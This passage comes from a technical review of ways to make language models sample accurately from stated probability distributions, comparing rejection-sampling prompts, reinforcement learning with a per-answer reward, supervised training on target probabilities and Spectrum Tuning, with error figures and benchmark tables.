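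The model still has to make a random decision about tails, which is the kind of task it does badly, but an error there affects the result less. If it accepts 60% of tails instead of 43%, heads make up 50/80 of the accepted flips, or 62.5%, so a 17-point error in the acceptance rate causes only a 7.5-point error in the result. A fully collapsed model still fails, since accepting every tail gives a fair coin and rejecting every tail gives only heads.

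Xiao and colleagues tested 101 coins, with chances of heads from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point, and added up the total variation distances. For Llama 3.1 70B, the sum was 19.8 with direct requests and 6.1 with the method, or about 0.20 and 0.06 per coin. Even a perfect sampler would have a sum of about 3.1, because each coin had only 100 flips. The method also reduced the error of the other three models.

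Part of the improvement came from Llama often leaving out $M$ by mistake when it calculated the acceptance probability. To test the prompt's contribution without random proposals, the researchers always proposed the same answer and set up each prompt so that the correct acceptance rate equalled the rate being tested. The total error was 11.9. When they told the model to include $M$, the error rose to 18.5, almost as high as with direct requests. But the full method with the correct calculation had an error of 7.4, so most of the benefit must come from combining the model's decisions with random proposals.

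The theoretical guarantee for rejection sampling is weak for very uneven coins. If the model's accept-or-reject decisions and its direct flips have the same maximum bias $c$, rejection sampling has a lower error bound than direct flipping only when $c$ is below 0.43 for a 70/30 coin, or about 0.05 for a 95/5 coin.

This method has little practical value when the target is known and code is available, because a program that can flip a fair coin can also flip a 70/30 coin. Xiao and colleagues agree that an external sampler is better in that case, but they are interested in systems that can't run code. They note that even the proposals don't need a random number generator, since half the prompts can propose heads and half tails. They haven't tested the method on targets that a prompt describes only in words, but it might be more useful there, because models are often better at recognising a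 suitable sample than at producing one.

### Rewarding underproduced answers

Training can change the model's output distribution so that a plain request works without extra text or repeated proposals. Arabi and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer gets a reward. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

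If every answer in a group gets the same reward, based on how closely the whole group matches the target, the model learns nothing, because subtracting the group's average leaves zero for each answer. Arabi and colleagues split 256 answers into four subgroups and compared the subgroups' scores. After training, the median error on most of the training targets was no lower than before.

Their solution gives each answer its own reward:

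$$A_i = 2\,(q - p)$$

Here $q$ is the target probability of that answer, and $p$ is its frequency among the other answers in the group. The reward is positive if the answer appears too rarely in the group and negative if it appears too often.

Suppose the target is 70% heads and a group contains four heads and one tail. For each head, three of the other four answers are heads, so $p$ is 0.75 and the reward is 2(0.70 − 0.75) = −0.1. For the tail, none of the other answers are tails, so the reward is 2(0.30 − 0) = 0.6. The average of the five rewards is 0.04. Subtracting this average from each reward gives −0.14 for each head and 0.56 for the tail, so training makes tails more likely.

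If all five answers are heads, each gets 2(0.7 − 1) = −0.6, which is also the average, so every advantage is zero. The method therefore can't correct a model that never varies. GPT-4o gave B a probability of about one in 2.5 million on the 70/30 prompt, so only about one in 39,000 groups of 64 answers would contain a B. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Arabi and colleagues trained, had the opposite fault on some targets. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, it gave heads a probability of 0.678. Training reduced this to 0.041, still about eight times the target.

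The size of the reward matters as well as its sign. When the researchers based the reward only on whether an answer was too rare or too common, training worked about as well on most targets but failed on those with many rare outcomes. In a group of 64 answers, an outcome with a target probability of 0.001 is usually absent from the other answers, so it looks too rare whenever it appears. This reward therefore keeps raising the outcome's probability until it reaches about 0.011.

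The next table compares methods on 100 targets from five families that weren't in the training data. The error is the median excess TV, which is the TV minus the error of a perfect sampler. MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Method | Sampling error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 0.518 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
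| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Per-answer reward | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Training with the per-answer reward removed 36% of the error on unseen families, with almost no effect on general ability. Some of this average improvement may come from a general shift towards certain numbers rather than from learning to follow a description. When Arabi and colleagues trained a model on a single distribution, its error on the same families fell by 33%, but it ignored the parameters in the prompt and got worse on two of the five families.

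Results were better on tasks with at most six listed answers, such as drawing a ball from an urn or answering a survey question with stated percentages. Training cut the error by 80% to 92% on new prompts of these two kinds, and by 61% to 72% on questions about book preferences, which the model hadn't trained on. It also lowered the MMLU score by 2.1 points.

Rewarding variety alone doesn't work, because the right amount of variety depends on the target distribution. A bonus for spread-out answers raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's error on the training targets from 0.477 to 0.663. *MaD-RL* (2026), from Meta, also reports that such bonuses only push towards a uniform distribution of tokens. Its method instead matches the distribution of a category of the output, such as a story's genre, which extends this kind of training to free text. In *MaD-RL*, squared distance, which Arabi and colleagues' reward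 reduces on average, is one of several measures that training can target.

### Training on the target probabilities

Supervised training doesn't need the model to produce a rare answer by chance. In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues, in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, trained models directly on target distributions. In the version that Arabi and colleagues used for comparison, the loss is

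$$-\sum_x q(x)\ln \pi(x)$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the model's probability of answer $x$. The loss is lowest when $\pi$ equals $q$. If B has a target of 0.3, training raises its probability even if the model has never answered B. The cost is that someone has to list the possible answers and compute the model's probability for each.

In the table above, supervised training severely damaged general ability, but the damage may have come from the training settings rather than the method itself. Arabi and colleagues updated all the weights, used a learning rate five times as high as in their own method, and applied no penalty for moving away from the original model. The 2024 study trained a small set of added weights for at most 50 steps and reported little change on a test of conversation.

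Baldelli and colleagues used supervised training on 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, using prompts that asked for one random number from a named distribution. One version trained the model on the correct probability of every next token. Suppose the target distribution is 17 with probability 0.5, 18 with 0.2 and 25 with 0.3, and the model writes one digit per token. The first digit should be 1 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3. After a 1, the next digit should be 7 with probability 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and 8 with probability 0.29. The other version trained the model only on numbers drawn from the target distribution. It needed about ten times as many updates but worked about as well.

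Both versions cut the Wasserstein error on 12 unseen families by a median factor of two to four. Some of those families closely resembled the training ones, but others were quite new, such as a curve with four separate peaks. The models' answers also became more varied on requests such as naming a city. The number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability grew by a factor of ten to a hundred. These requests have no agreed target, so more varied answers aren't necessarily more accurate. The training also impaired some models' general ability, especially in arithmetic.

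### When the stated distribution is wrong

A sampler that follows a stated distribution perfectly also reproduces its errors. TV obeys the inequality

$$\mathrm{TV}(\text{samples},\text{truth}) \le \mathrm{TV}(\text{samples},\text{stated}) + \mathrm{TV}(\text{stated},\text{truth})$$

External sampling with many draws makes the first term on the right nearly zero but doesn't change the second. GPT-4o's stated survey percentages had an average error of 0.22, so a million draws from them would also have an average error of about 0.22.

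Sampling faithfully from the stated distribution can make the result worse if that distribution is wrong. If people split 90/10 and the model states 60/40, samples that match the stated split have an error of 0.3, while a collapsed model that always gives the popular answer has an error of 0.1. The string and rejection experiments can't detect this problem because their prompts contained the correct probabilities. For real populations, researchers should check the stated percentages against known results, and perhaps correct them, before sampling from them.

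Training on real data can improve both the distribution and the sampling. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained base models on more than 40 data sources, including survey answers, individual preferences and random draws. Each training example describes a task and then gives several outputs in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs. It has to predict the first output from the description alone, so it does best by matching its probabilities to the distribution of the real outputs.

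The researchers tested three model families on seven datasets from other sources, including the book preferences and global opinions described earlier. They compared the models' probabilities for the valid answers with the target distributions.

| Version | Average Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.083 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 |

Spectrum Tuning reached the same average divergence, 0.069, when it started from instruction-tuned models instead, so its advantage over those models comes from the training rather than the starting point. Compared with the base models, it was better in 10 of 21 cases, equal in 10 and worse in one. It also made the models much easier to use without examples in the prompt, raising the probability they put on valid answers from about half in the base models to over 90%.

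These models perform about as well as base models on general tests, but usually worse than instruction-tuned ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best reply may conflict with matching a distribution, in which case users may need a different model for each.
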